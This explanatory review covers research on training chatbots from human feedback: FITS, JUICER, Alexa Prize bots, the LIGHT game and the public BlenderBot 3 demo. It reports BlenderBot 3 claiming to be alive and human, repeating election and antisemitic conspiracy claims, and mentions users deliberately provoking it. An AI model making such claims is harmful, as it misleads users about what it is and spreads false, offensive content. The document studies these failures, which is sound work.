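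where $s^-$ is the model's score for the bad token and $s^+$ its score for the alternative. The penalty is large when the model prefers the bad token and shrinks towards zero as the alternative pulls ahead. Averaged over all the test conversations, F1 was 14.9 for plain BlenderBot 2, 16.7 for Xu and colleagues' version of DIRECTOR and 17.8 for the new method. Adolphs and colleagues did not ask people to talk to these bots.

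### A second round, and a much larger model

Workers' conversations evaluating the retrained bots became a second round of training data. Retraining SeeKeR on it with the best combination raised F1 from 19.0 to 19.5 on familiar tasks and from 20.9 to 21.5 on the 114 new ones. These gains are small, and human raters did not evaluate the result. The second training set also appears to include the first, since the dataset's totals only add up that way. It had 70,351 bot messages, compared with 38,523 in the first, so the improvement may come from more feedback rather than from feedback on a better bot. Hancock and colleagues had separated these two effects in their study by keeping the number of examples equal.

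Feedback on small models could also help train larger ones, which would let developers keep using old feedback when they replace their models, as they often do. Xu and colleagues tested BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters and whose training data included component-level corrections from FITS. Workers accepted 64.8% of its messages and gave it an average rating of 4.08, the best results in the study. Meta built BlenderBot 3 from the language model OPT-175B, for which workers accepted 31.0% of messages when its input had no examples and 43.0% when it included five examples for each step.

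This comparison can't show how much the feedback contributed, because FITS was only one of about twenty datasets that Shuster and colleagues used to fine-tune BlenderBot 3. The others covered question answering, web search, everyday conversation and booking tasks. OPT-175B had none of this fine-tuning. SeeKeR, a far smaller model, also beat OPT-175B before receiving any feedback, so fine-tuning for conversation with search clearly helps by itself. Isolating the effect of FITS would require a 175-billion-parameter model trained on all the other datasets but not FITS. It is reasonable to expect some benefit, since a corrected search query is a good example regardless of which bot made the mistake.

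### JUICER: filling in the missing feedback

The FITS workers were paid to judge every message, whereas organic users rate only a small share and rarely write a better reply. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, tested how much a bot can still learn when most of the judgments and corrections are missing. They kept them for a random 20% of the bot messages in the first-round training set, which left 7,768 labelled messages and 1,376 corrected replies. They kept all the written complaints, because a complaint is part of the conversation and a developer would have it anyway.

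Their method, JUICER, has four steps:

1. Train two models on the labelled fifth of the data. One is a satisfaction classifier. The other is a "reply corrector", which receives the conversation, a bad reply and the user's complaint, and writes a better reply.
2. Use the classifier to label the other four fifths.
3. Use the corrector to rewrite the bad replies.
4. Retrain the chatbot on the good replies and the rewritten ones. DIRECTOR can learn from the bad ones too.

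In one published example, a worker asked which two sides fought in the Wars of the Roses, and the bot answered "the English and the French." The worker objected that this did not match the search results. The corrector then wrote that the war was between two royal families, the houses of York and Lancaster, and this correction became a training example for the original question.

Some complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", don't help in writing a better reply. JUICER therefore compares the meaning of each complaint with that of the bot's next message. If they are similar, the complaint probably contained something the bot could use. About 62% of cases passed this filter. For each, the corrector wrote 60 candidate replies and the classifier chose the best.

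The corrector rewrote replies much better when it also trained on "self-corrections", cases in which a bad reply drew a complaint and the bot's next message was good. Its F1 on the validation data rose from 17.1 to 21.4. But in FITS, the message after a complaint was often the worker's own correction, copied in as the bot's reply, or a reply the bot produced using the worker's query. Workers therefore probably contributed to some of the self-corrections, and the corrector may have seen some of the feedback that the experiment was supposed to withhold. A deployed bot would have to recover from its mistakes without this help.

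Crowdworkers again judged the retrained bots in conversation. The last row repeats the best result with all the FITS feedback.

| BlenderBot 2 retrained on | Good | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| 1,376 corrected replies | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 45.5% | 3.34 |
| All component-level corrections and verdicts, DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 3.38 |

JUICER came within 1.5 points of the method that had every label. Half of its 12.3-point gain came from the 1,376 ordinary corrections alone. The classifier and corrector together added 2.5 points, and learning from bad replies with DIRECTOR added another 3.6. The human evaluation didn't separate the benefit of the rewritten replies from that of the extra good replies the classifier had found. The rewritten replies raised F1 slightly, from 15.8 to 16.2 on familiar tasks and from 17.9 to 18.5 on new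 ones.

Early corrections seem to help far more than later ones. In Xu and colleagues' study, workers accepted 39.4% of BlenderBot 2's messages with 1,376 corrections and 40.3% with all 6,601. But the larger set produced a much better conversation rating (3.37 against 2.89), so the share of accepted messages may not capture all of the improvement.

Shi and colleagues also fixed a weakness in how DIRECTOR learns from workers' verdicts. When a worker rejects a message, DIRECTOR treats every word in it as bad, including words that belong in a good answer. In FITS, 28.4% of the tokens in bad replies also appeared in the workers' corrections. When they stopped penalising these shared tokens, the share of good messages rose from 45.5% to 47.8%, but the rating fell from 3.34 to 3.25.

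### What the paid workers made easier

The feedback that helped most in FITS also took the most effort to give. A worker had to read the search results, work out which part of the system had failed, and supply the missing query or passage. Xu and colleagues expected that asking the public for this much detail would put people off using the bot, and thought quick verdicts or free text might work better there. Their ranking shows how much each kind of feedback helps once a developer has it, so a lower-ranked kind could still be the better choice if organic users give it far more often.

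JUICER relies on free text, and its satisfaction classifier benefited from the workers' cooperation. Shi and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the classifier's accuracy on good and on bad messages, so guessing scores 50%. On FITS, the classifier scored about 75% when it saw only the conversation and the bot's reply, and about 95% when it also saw the person's next message. The next message made the task easier because workers were instructed to explain what was wrong after every bad reply, so the classifier only had to recognise an explanation.

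The team then applied the same classifier, without retraining it, to 923 bot messages from 81 real conversations between BlenderBot 3 and the public. Crowdworkers had checked which of these messages were good. Giving the classifier the user's next message raised its balanced accuracy only from 56.6% to 59.7%, though its balanced F1 rose from 64.8 to 71.2. At 60% balanced accuracy, a classifier given 100 good and 100 bad messages would mislabel about 80 of them, and JUICER would then rewrite some good replies and train on some bad ones.

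Some of the loss probably comes from the change of bot and topics, as well as from how organic users behave, because the classifier did much worse on these conversations even without the user's next message (57% compared with 75%). Training on labelled conversations from the public might recover part of that loss. But the user's reply also helped the classifier less, adding 3 points of balanced accuracy instead of 20 and 6 points of F1 instead of 12, which fits with organic users often not explaining what went wrong.

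When BlenderBot 3 users explained what the bot should have said, the corrector could use their explanations. After one user said they had no family, the bot asked whether they belonged to the Family Motor Coach Association. The user suggested that it apologize for the assumption, and the corrector wrote an apology. Another user was going to bed when the bot made a remark about science fiction. The user pointed out that it could have said good night, and the corrector wrote "Have a good night!"

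More recent evidence suggests that people often give this kind of feedback when they want something done. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It classified 26.5% of the messages as further attempts at the same request with some feedback or clarification, and only 1.25% as expressions of praise or satisfaction. The further attempts provide a lot of usable text, but these figures don't show how many bad replies drew no comment.

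Users don't always tell a chatbot when they are dissatisfied. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 people to talk to one of 20 recent models about their own tasks and to note privately what they thought of its replies. One inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a conference trip and got a standard checklist. Privately, they found it generic and noticed that it ignored the conference, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown. A satisfaction classifier could easily have mistaken that message for one from a contented user moving on to the next step.

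## Volunteer users before BlenderBot 3: Alexa Prize chatbots and the LIGHT game

Unpaid users can leave whenever they like and don't have to explain what went wrong. Before BlenderBot 3, researchers reached them through the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams, launched in 2016, and through LIGHT, Facebook's fantasy game. Retraining the chatbot on LIGHT players' messages made players slightly more likely to keep playing. Three Alexa Prize teams found some useful signal in users' scores and complaints, but none showed in a live test that training on this feedback made users more satisfied.

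### Learning from Alexa users' scores

In the Alexa Prize, owners of Amazon's Echo speakers talked to a randomly chosen student-built bot. In 2017, the system asked them at the end of the conversation to rate from 1 to 5 how much they would like to speak with the bot again. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) reports that fewer than half of the conversations received a score. Each score also covered a whole conversation rather than individual replies.

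*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2017) describes the University of Montreal's Alexa Prize entry, which had 22 components that each proposed replies. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the candidates included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits" and "bye doggie". The team used feedback only to train the network that chose among the candidates.

This network first learned from crowdworkers, who gave 199,678 candidate replies a label from 1 to 5. The team then tried several ways of improving it with a few thousand scored conversations. The most direct was a learning rule called REINFORCE. For each reply $a$ that an earlier version of the bot had sent after conversation $h$, it changed the network's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

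$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid h)}\; r\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of choosing the reply, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the reply more likely. The reward $r$ is the user's score divided by the number of turns, or zero if the user's next message was negative. The fraction corrects for the earlier version having assigned different probabilities to replies.

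The scores were hard to learn from. When the team trained a separate model to predict them, its predictions correlated only 0.19 with the real scores, and its squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always guessing the average. Serban and colleagues suggest this was because the speech recogniser often misheard people, one misunderstanding at the end could ruin a good conversation, and scores also depended on the user's mood and expectations.

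Another version was trained in a simulation. The simulator drew situations from real conversations and predicted what kind of message the user would send next, but the rewards came from the crowdworkers' labels, not from users' scores.

The team compared the versions in three live tests in the summer of 2017, assigning users at random and counting only each person's first score. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

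| How the bot chose its replies | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with crowdworker labels | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |
| REINFORCE on users' scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |
| Hand-written rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 | – | – |
| REINFORCE on predicted scores | 2.84 ± 0.23 | – | – |
| Crowdworker labels only | 2.80 ± 0.21 | – | – |
| Crowdworker labels, then predicted scores | 2.74 ± 0.21 | – | – |

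Training on users' scores did no better than the hand-written rule, which used an answer from Amazon's question-answering service if there was one and a template reply otherwise. The simulation-trained version won the first test, but its lead disappeared in the next two. The average difference between it and the REINFORCE version across the three tests, weighted by their precision, is about zero.

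Serban and colleagues point out that both versions scored above 2.86 in the later tests. However, those tests did not include the hand-written rule, the team had made small changes to the bot, and the users were changing as the summer holidays ended. Topic seems to have mattered about as much as method. With the two best versions, conversations averaged 3.17 when the bot asked about animals, food or films, and 2.91 when it asked about news or politics. The team suspected that many users were children.

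The length of a conversation is always available, even when the user gives no score. Shalyminov and colleagues, who built Heriot-Watt University's bot Alana, therefore trained a reply-choosing network on length. They tested whether it ranked a reply that a user had praised above a random one. With 500,000 training examples, it did so 82.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a network trained on scores. With up to a million examples, which were easy to get because they needed no scores, it reached 87%.

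This was a fairly easy test, since a random reply is often off topic. Conversation length also had a correlation of only 0.11 with users' scores. Longer conversations contained more praise but also more negative feedback, as expected when users have more turns to give either. Alana used the network live, but the team reported no live comparison of the two training signals. Commercial chatbot developers later trained on similar measures of engagement.

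### Predicting a complaint before sending the reply

A complaint is easier to trace to a particular reply than a score is, because it usually follows the reply that caused it. *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) studied complaints to Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's entry in the 2019–20 competition. Part of the bot used GPT-2, a generative model, to chat about users' daily lives and feelings.

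The annotators found errors in 53 of 100 randomly chosen replies, but users immediately expressed dissatisfaction with only 8 of those 53. A system that learned only from complaints would have missed most of the errors. Some users tried to help, including one who explained cleaning a room as "you pick things up and put them away".

Some of the bot's errors were due to unclear input. In 22 of the 100 cases, even the annotator found the user's last message unclear, often because of speech recognition errors or background noise. Of the replies left after excluding these cases and those in which the user was already unhappy, 46% still contained an error.

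Users were least tolerant of repetition, which predicted six of the eight kinds of dissatisfaction that See and Manning tracked, including some that involved no criticism, such as asking to stop. Logical errors did not significantly predict any of them. Users could also be dissatisfied with a reply that had no obvious error. Some reacted with suspicion to questions like "What are you up to today?", asking, for example, whether the bot was spying on them. If the bot failed to deal with a complaint, the user became more likely to criticise it, swear at it or quit after its next error.

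See and Manning then built a model to predict dissatisfaction before the bot sent a reply. A classifier first labelled users' reactions in about 315,000 past exchanges, and the new model learned to predict these labels from the conversation up to and including the bot's reply. This is harder than recognising a complaint after the user has made it, as the self-feeding chatbot did. The predictions correlated with human labels at only 0.28.

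Much of what the model had learned concerned the user's state. Its predictions were higher when the user was already dissatisfied, but they had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the reply contained an error. The model would therefore be a poor error detector, but it could still be useful for reranking, because the candidate replies all follow the same conversation.

To test this, the team took 270 conversations in which a good reply was possible and generated 20 candidate replies for each. An evaluator from the team, who did not know which reply was which, preferred the model's choice in 46.3% of cases and a random candidate in 35.6%. If the two were equally good, the model's choices would do this well or better about 3% of the time.

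By one expert's judgment, using the predictions was slightly better than choosing at random. The test did not compare the model with the live bot's usual rule, which was to send the longest candidate that contained a question. Stanford AI Lab said in its account of the work that the team had not yet built the predictor into Chirpy Cardinal.

### A game that collected training data

LIGHT learned from what players wrote, which avoided having to interpret scores and complaints. Each mini-game placed a player and a bot at a location in a medieval fantasy world and gave each of them a character with a backstory. They then exchanged six messages each in character. The game ran on Facebook Messenger, and its advertisements targeted people interested in online gaming and role-playing (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021, *Dialogue in the Wild*).

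After each message, the player received an automatic acting score. A retrieval model ranked the message against thousands of stored ones by how well it fitted the character and the conversation. A message in the top 100 earned four stars, one in the top 1,000 three, one in the top 2,000 two, and any other message one. Stars counted towards a leaderboard and badges. The score gave players a reason to stay in character, but it favoured predictable lines, so an original line could score badly.

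When a mini-game ended, the player could move to a new place, wait for a new character to arrive, switch to a different pair of characters, or quit. The continue rate is the share of mini-games after which the player continued. The game assigned a random bot to each mini-game, so the team could compare bots by their continue rates without asking anyone for a rating.

Shuster and colleagues trained only on the players' messages, and a comparison supported leaving out the bots' messages. When tested on players' conversations, a model trained on players' messages scored 86.05% on hits@1/20, while one trained on the bots' messages scored 73.96%. The team later trained a generative model on both kinds of message, with a token marking who wrote each one, but it predicted players' messages no better than a model trained on players' messages alone.

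### What improved over three rounds

The first bots learned from about 111,000 messages that crowdworkers had written in the same fantasy setting. The team then retrained the bots with 50,982 messages from players, deployed the new bots, and added another 180,010 messages for the third round. The table gives hits@1/20 on conversations held out from training.

| Training data | Players' conversations | Crowdworkers', familiar places | Crowdworkers', new places |
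|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: crowdworkers only | 81.61% | 87.12% | 82.43% |
| Round 2: plus 50,982 messages | 84.60% | 87.65% | 82.70% |
| Round 3: plus another 180,010 | 87.63% | 87.72% | 83.48% |

Accuracy rose by 6 points on players' conversations but by about 1 point or less on crowdworkers', so most of the benefit came from learning how players talk. This was still useful because the bots had to talk to players.

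Players' choices are better evidence that the bots improved. In the second round, the team deployed bots trained with and without the new data at the same time, in two sizes. Some also had an adjustment that made their replies less generic.

| Training data | Less generic replies | 90 million parameters | 622 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | No | 72.2% | 69.9% |
| Crowdworkers | Yes | 74.1% | 69.9% |
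| Crowdworkers and players | No | 73.6% | 70.6% |
| Crowdworkers and players | Yes | 75.2% | 71.8% |

The players' data raised the continue rate in all four comparisons, by an average of 1.3 ± 0.7 percentage points. If a player continues with the same probability $c$ after every mini-game, the expected number of mini-games is $1/(1-c)$. An increase from 72.2% to 73.6% would then raise the expected number per player from about 3.6 to about 3.8.

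The improvement, measured by unpaid users' own choices, is real but small. For comparison, offering three ways to continue instead of one in the menu at the end of each mini-game raised the continue rate by 3.3 points with the same bot. The live comparison covers only the first retraining. Shuster and colleagues reported accuracy but no continue rates for the third round, which added much more data.

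The larger bots did better on the automatic measures, but players were about 3 points less likely to continue after talking to one. To find out why, the team had crowdworkers talk to one bot of each size. The larger bot went off topic less often and was less likely to confuse characters or places, but workers marked 5.3% of its messages as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% for the smaller one. Unlike players, who could leave when bored, the paid workers finished their conversations regardless, and they gave the two bots almost the same overall rating (3.69 and 3.67).

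### Were players' messages better value?

With equal amounts of training data, training on players' messages gave 83.59% accuracy on players' conversations, compared with 80.63% for crowdworkers' messages. Training on all the players' messages gave 85.95%, and combining both sources gave 87.2%. A test on players' conversations favours data from players, so this comparison can't show that their messages were better examples of conversation in general. Players wrote "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers and "smiles" 12.9 times as often, and they mentioned harvests less often.

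Data from the game was also cheaper than data from crowdworkers, but the figure of one fifth the price per message overstates the saving. According to the 2021 version of the LIGHT study, this figure covers all 462,000 messages in the game, and the bots wrote half of them. Only players' messages served as training examples, so each usable message cost about two fifths as much as a crowdworker's. Even so, reaching 80.63% accuracy cost more than eight times as much with crowdworkers' messages as with players'.

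The team found no benefit in discarding low-scoring conversations. Accuracy fell slightly, from 87.06% to 86.69%, when it removed those with fewer than six stars, and to 85.38% when it removed those with fewer than nine. The result is stronger than it looks because the test conversations all had at least nine stars, which should have favoured training on high-scoring ones.

### What an ordinary chat page lacks

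Imitating players suited LIGHT because the player and the bot both played characters. See and Manning contrast this with the Alexa Prize, where the user and the bot have different roles. Serban and colleagues had also noted that people speak differently to a bot than to each other and expect different answers from it. On an ordinary chat page, the user and the bot have the same role only during small talk.

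The players also had a reason to write well. The advertisements attracted people who liked role-playing, and the stars and leaderboard rewarded them for doing it properly. Only 4% of the conversations in the training data were incomplete. A chat page open to everyone attracts people who are just curious or want to see what they can make the bot say, and it usually doesn't reward thoughtful messages. This difference in motivation is probably the most important one, because a model trained to imitate users learns to copy whatever they write, including their bad messages.

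Hostile language also did less harm in LIGHT, because people were playing characters. A thief in the game can threaten to steal another character's money, but the same threat from an assistant to its user would be offensive. People spoke to Chirpy Cardinal as themselves, and Stanford AI Lab estimated that more than 10% of its conversations contained profanity and overtly offensive language. A bot that imitated those users could repeat their insults to someone else outside any fictional setting.

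LIGHT's store of vetted replies was another safeguard. A chat page could use one too, but BlenderBot 3 generated its replies, so Meta could not check them all in advance.

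## What the public said and did when BlenderBot 3 went online

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, on an ordinary chat page without characters to play or stars to earn. By 17 November, the users who agreed to share their data had held 227,637 conversations with it. They rated fewer than one in twenty of its messages. Crowdworkers who later read the messages that users had given a thumbs down thought about half of them were fine.

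### How the demo worked

BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion parameters, about 58 times as many as BlenderBot 2. It could search the internet and save notes about the user and itself for later. Like SeeKeR, it used one network for every step of producing a reply, with a special token marking which step came next. A separate safety classifier checked each reply. If it flagged one, the system sent a stock message instead, typically one that changed the subject.

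Users first had to confirm that they were over 18 and that they understood the bot was for research and entertainment and could say untrue or offensive things. They also had to promise not to share personal information or deliberately provoke the bot into offensive statements. A checkbox that stayed on the screen let them exclude a conversation from the data Meta planned to release.

Each bot message had a thumbs up and a thumbs down icon. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, and the user could answer in the chat. Unlike the self-feeding chatbot, it asked only after a click, so it didn't interrupt satisfied users by mistake, but Meta got no corrections from unhappy users who didn't click.

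### The launch weekend

The demo opened on a Friday, and people spent the weekend posting its worst replies. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) describes screenshots from Wall Street Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz in which the bot claimed that Donald Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich." According to ITPro Today's *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies*, the bot also said it was "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy. CNN had similar conversations with it. *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive* (Thorbecke) reports that the bot called itself "alive" and "human", said it had a wife, and claimed there was "definitely a lot of evidence" that the 2020 election was stolen.

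BlenderBot 3's opinions changed from one conversation to the next. It approved of Joe Biden in one chat with Bloomberg's reporters and supported Bernie Sanders in another. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, lists its descriptions of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, which ranged from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative". Geo News (2022) reports that it told the BBC that Zuckerberg's company "exploits people for money". Such variation is normal for a generative model, whose answers depend on the wording of the question, the search results and the earlier conversation.

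Users could influence BlenderBot 3 within a chat, but Meta did not retrain the model that weekend, so most of what people complained about must have come from its original training or from web pages it found. A reader might still conclude that users had taught it to say these things, because Hearing's article describes the bot as learning from its conversations, and Meyer compares it with Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that denied the Holocaust in 2016 and soon went offline.

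Meta left the demo running. Its launch post, by Shuster and colleagues, had warned that the bot could make rude or offensive comments. On 8 August, Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, added a note to the post. She called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that public demos were important for building robust chatbots. She reported that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's responses as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic. Meyer thought the defence was fair, since few people would want a company to discover such problems only after a full launch.

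Crowdworkers later checked a sample of messages from August to November and found 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate. With about 12 bot messages in an average conversation, that is one inappropriate message for every seven or eight conversations. The rate at which users flagged messages stayed at 0.10% over the whole period, about a tenth of what the crowdworkers found. The crowdworkers' figure is a better estimate of how often the bot said something offensive than the screenshots or Pineau's figures, because people post the most shocking replies and the flag rate counts only the replies that someone reported. The crowdworkers had no separate category for false statements, so there is no similar estimate for claims like the one about Trump.

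### How often people rated messages

The logs up to 17 November contain over 5.2 million messages, or about 23 per conversation. In their report on BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues found that 31% of users rated at least one message and that 19% of conversations contained a rating. Users rated between 3.9% and 4.5% of bot messages, depending on which of the report's counts one uses. Likes and dislikes were about equally common. As the reason for a dislike, users chose "nonsensical" for 1.04% of all bot messages, "off topic" for 0.85%, "other" for 0.2% and "inappropriate" for 0.1%.

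One reason for the low numbers is that rating a message interrupts the chat. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023), 40 paid participants talked to the bot for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, then completed a questionnaire and an interview. Most said they were willing to help the research by giving feedback, but in the interviews some explained why they might not do so in practice. One said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it. I'm not looking to [evaluate] it."

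Behrooz and colleagues conclude that a more absorbing conversation may produce less feedback, so a better bot could receive fewer thumbs up. Their data only weakly support this conclusion. The half of participants who saw a simple cartoon face beside the chat found the conversation more engaging than the others did (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5). They were slightly less interested in seeing why the bot had sent a message, but said they were more willing to give feedback (4.1 against 3.6). Neither of the last two differences was statistically significant, and the questionnaire measured what people said they would do rather than how often they clicked.

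The team suggests asking for feedback between topics or when the user seems less absorbed. That might bring in more ratings, but they would come from different moments in the conversation, so a developer couldn't compare the new rates with the old ones.

### Standard and adversarial conversations

Some people chatted, some tested the bot's limits, and some sent abuse. Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise. By this measure, 60,128 conversations (26%) were adversarial and 167,509 were standard. The report rounds the adversarial share to 30% and describes it as a share of participants, although the split is between conversations, and one person could have had both kinds.

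The size of the adversarial group depends heavily on the threshold. It grows to 42% of conversations at a threshold of 2%, and to 47% at 1%. Even at 5%, one flagged message makes a conversation of fewer than 20 messages adversarial, so someone who swore once in a short chat is grouped with someone who insulted the bot for an hour. The classifier also made many mistakes. When the team tested it on labelled messages from the deployment, its F1 score for finding unsafe ones was only 51. That score somewhat understates the classifier's performance, because the only unsafe bot messages that reached users were ones it had missed.

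Even this rough split separates very different conversations. Three crowdworkers judged each of about 13,000 messages from people and the bot, with disagreements settled by majority vote.

| Crowdworkers' verdict | People, all | Bot, all | People, standard | Bot, standard | People, adversarial | Bot, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 66.3% | 83.1% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 45.5% | 77.2% |
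| Inappropriate | 10.3% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 23.0% | 2.4% |
| Ignores the last message | 10.7% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 5.8% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| Nonsensical | 5.7% | 6.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| Off topic | 4.6% | 2.1% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Repetitive | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

The most common fault in people's messages was ignoring what the bot had just said. This doesn't show that the bot was better at conversation than people were, because a user has every right to ignore the bot. If the bot asks about your favourite film, you can ask about the weather instead, but a bot that did the same to you would be annoying.

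These users were poor models for a chatbot to imitate, since a third of their messages were bad by the standard one would apply to a bot. Removing the adversarial conversations doesn't solve the problem, because a quarter of people's messages in standard conversations were bad too. Even with the strictest threshold, which allows no flagged messages in most conversations, crowdworkers rejected 19%. LIGHT's developers could train on nearly everything their players wrote, but doing the same here would have been a bad idea.

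The bot's main problem was failing to follow the conversation. It ignored the user's last message or wrote nonsense far more often than it said anything inappropriate. All its faults were more common in adversarial conversations. Its share of good messages was 8 percentage points lower in those conversations than in standard ones, compared with a 30-point drop for users.

### What a thumbs down was worth

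Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge messages that users had rated. If every user were careful and shared the crowdworkers' standards, the crowdworkers would agree with nearly all the users' likes and dislikes.

| User's reaction to the bot's message | Messages | Good, all | Good, standard | Good, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
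| Thumbs down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Crowdworkers thought 49% of the disliked messages were good, when the four reasons for disliking a message are weighted by how often users chose them. A developer who treated every thumbs down as proof of a bad message would therefore disagree with the crowdworkers about half the time. The result varied widely with the reason given, as crowdworkers rejected 62% of the messages that users had marked off topic but only 30% of those marked "other".

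Still, a thumbs down is quite informative, because most of the bot's messages were good to begin with. If the percentages in the table hold for all the messages in each row, crowdworkers would have judged roughly 500,000 messages bad. Users gave a thumbs down to about 29,000 of these, or 6%, and to 1.2% of the good messages, so a bad message was nearly five times as likely to get one. A thumbs up is weaker evidence, since a good message was only about twice as likely to get one as a bad message.

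By the same estimate, users gave no thumbs down to about 94% of the bad messages, so the lack of a thumbs down is weak evidence that a message was good. Users of Stanford's Alexa bot had also said little about its errors.

When a user and the crowdworkers disagreed, the user may have been joking, careless or trying to mislead the bot, but the user also knew things the crowdworkers did not. "Nonsensical" shared a menu entry with "incorrect", so a user who noticed a factual error would naturally choose it. A crowdworker could easily miss such an error in a fluent, relevant sentence about an unfamiliar football team. This may be why crowdworkers accepted more than half of the messages marked nonsensical. They would also struggle to tell that a reasonable film recommendation was useless because the user had already seen the film.

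The person who needs an answer may also judge a reply more strictly than someone who only reads the conversation. In the FITS experiments, workers who talked to BlenderBot 3 themselves accepted 64.8% of its messages, while the crowdworkers who read the public's conversations accepted 83.1%. The difference fits this explanation, but it isn't all due to point of view, because the FITS workers had specific tasks for the bot, which probably made their conversations harder.

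Crowdworkers also disagree with each other, and a majority vote hides this. Xu and colleagues see the high rate of disagreement over disliked messages as a sign that replies in open conversation are hard to judge. There may be no right answer for a message marked inappropriate, because people differ about what is offensive.

Hostile users don't seem to have ruined the feedback. Crowdworkers agreed with users' "off topic" and "nonsensical" labels slightly more often in adversarial conversations than in standard ones, partly because the bot did worse there. Likes were less reliable. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers accepted 80.9% of liked messages, only 4 points more than unrated ones, compared with a 7-point difference in standard conversations. Someone trying to get the bot to say something awful may well like the message when it does. Meta also developed algorithms to find such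 users from their behaviour across conversations.

### How the audience changed the numbers

Before the launch, Meta recruited a first group of users with a small advertising campaign. Xu and colleagues report that these users had far fewer adversarial conversations than those who came after the launch, set off the safety classifier less, and talked much less about Meta or divisive politics. They give no figures for the two groups. After the launch, many conversations were about political issues, Facebook and Zuckerberg, probably in part because people had read that the chatbot called Zuckerberg creepy and asked it about him.

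The press coverage therefore affected the training data as well as Meta's reputation. Retraining a bot on these conversations would train it heavily to answer provocative questions about Meta, which is useful only if later users also ask them.

The like rate fell as the audience changed. Shuster and colleagues' first report gave a like rate of 4.0% for the 175-billion-parameter model. When the same model served as the baseline in the later test of BlenderBot 3x, users liked only 2.12% of its messages. The model's safety classifier had improved in the meantime, so there is no obvious reason for the bot to have become worse.

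Dislikes fell by about as much. If the flags in the launch post are read as shares of messages, they add up to 3.0%, compared with 1.63% in the later test. Users gave about 1.3 likes for every dislike both times. It seems that the later users were less inclined to rate anything but had much the same opinion of the bot.

Hostile users explain only part of the fall in likes. In the logs from August to November, users liked 2.58% of the bot's messages in standard conversations and 1.48% in adversarial ones. Even with the strictest threshold, the rate in standard conversations was only 3.0%. People who came out of curiosity may have been friendly without feeling any duty to help with the research.

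A developer can't tell from a rising or falling like rate whether a chatbot has improved. Comparing two versions requires showing them to similar users over the same period, as LIGHT's developers had done.

Xu and colleagues also blame the page's design for some of the hostility. In LIGHT, people were role-playing, so they had little reason to taunt the bot about being a machine. Xu and colleagues suggest that a friendly face beside the chat could encourage friendlier conversations, and they cite the interface study in support. In that study, people who saw the face rated the bot higher on emotional awareness (3.5 against 2.5), the only clearly significant result among 13 comparisons. The study didn't measure whether they were nicer to the bot.

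### The released data and the end of the demo

Meta published the conversations in 2023, along with the report on BlenderBot 3x. The release page by Xu and colleagues lists over 353,000 conversations, about 6.2 million messages and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback, while the report gives 5.9 million messages and 154,000 pieces of feedback. The page describes the dataset as an order of magnitude larger than existing releases. The release also includes crowdworkers' judgments of about 23,000 messages and a filtered version that leaves out conversations in which the user triggered a safety classifier. It also contains the written feedback, which Meta did not use to train BlenderBot 3x.

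The release covers a longer period than the logs that Xu and colleagues analysed. It adds about 125,000 conversations and about a million messages, which suggests that the later conversations averaged around 8 messages, compared with 23 before. Interest may have faded, or people may have visited briefly out of curiosity. Either way, analysing the full release as a single set combines two quite different periods.

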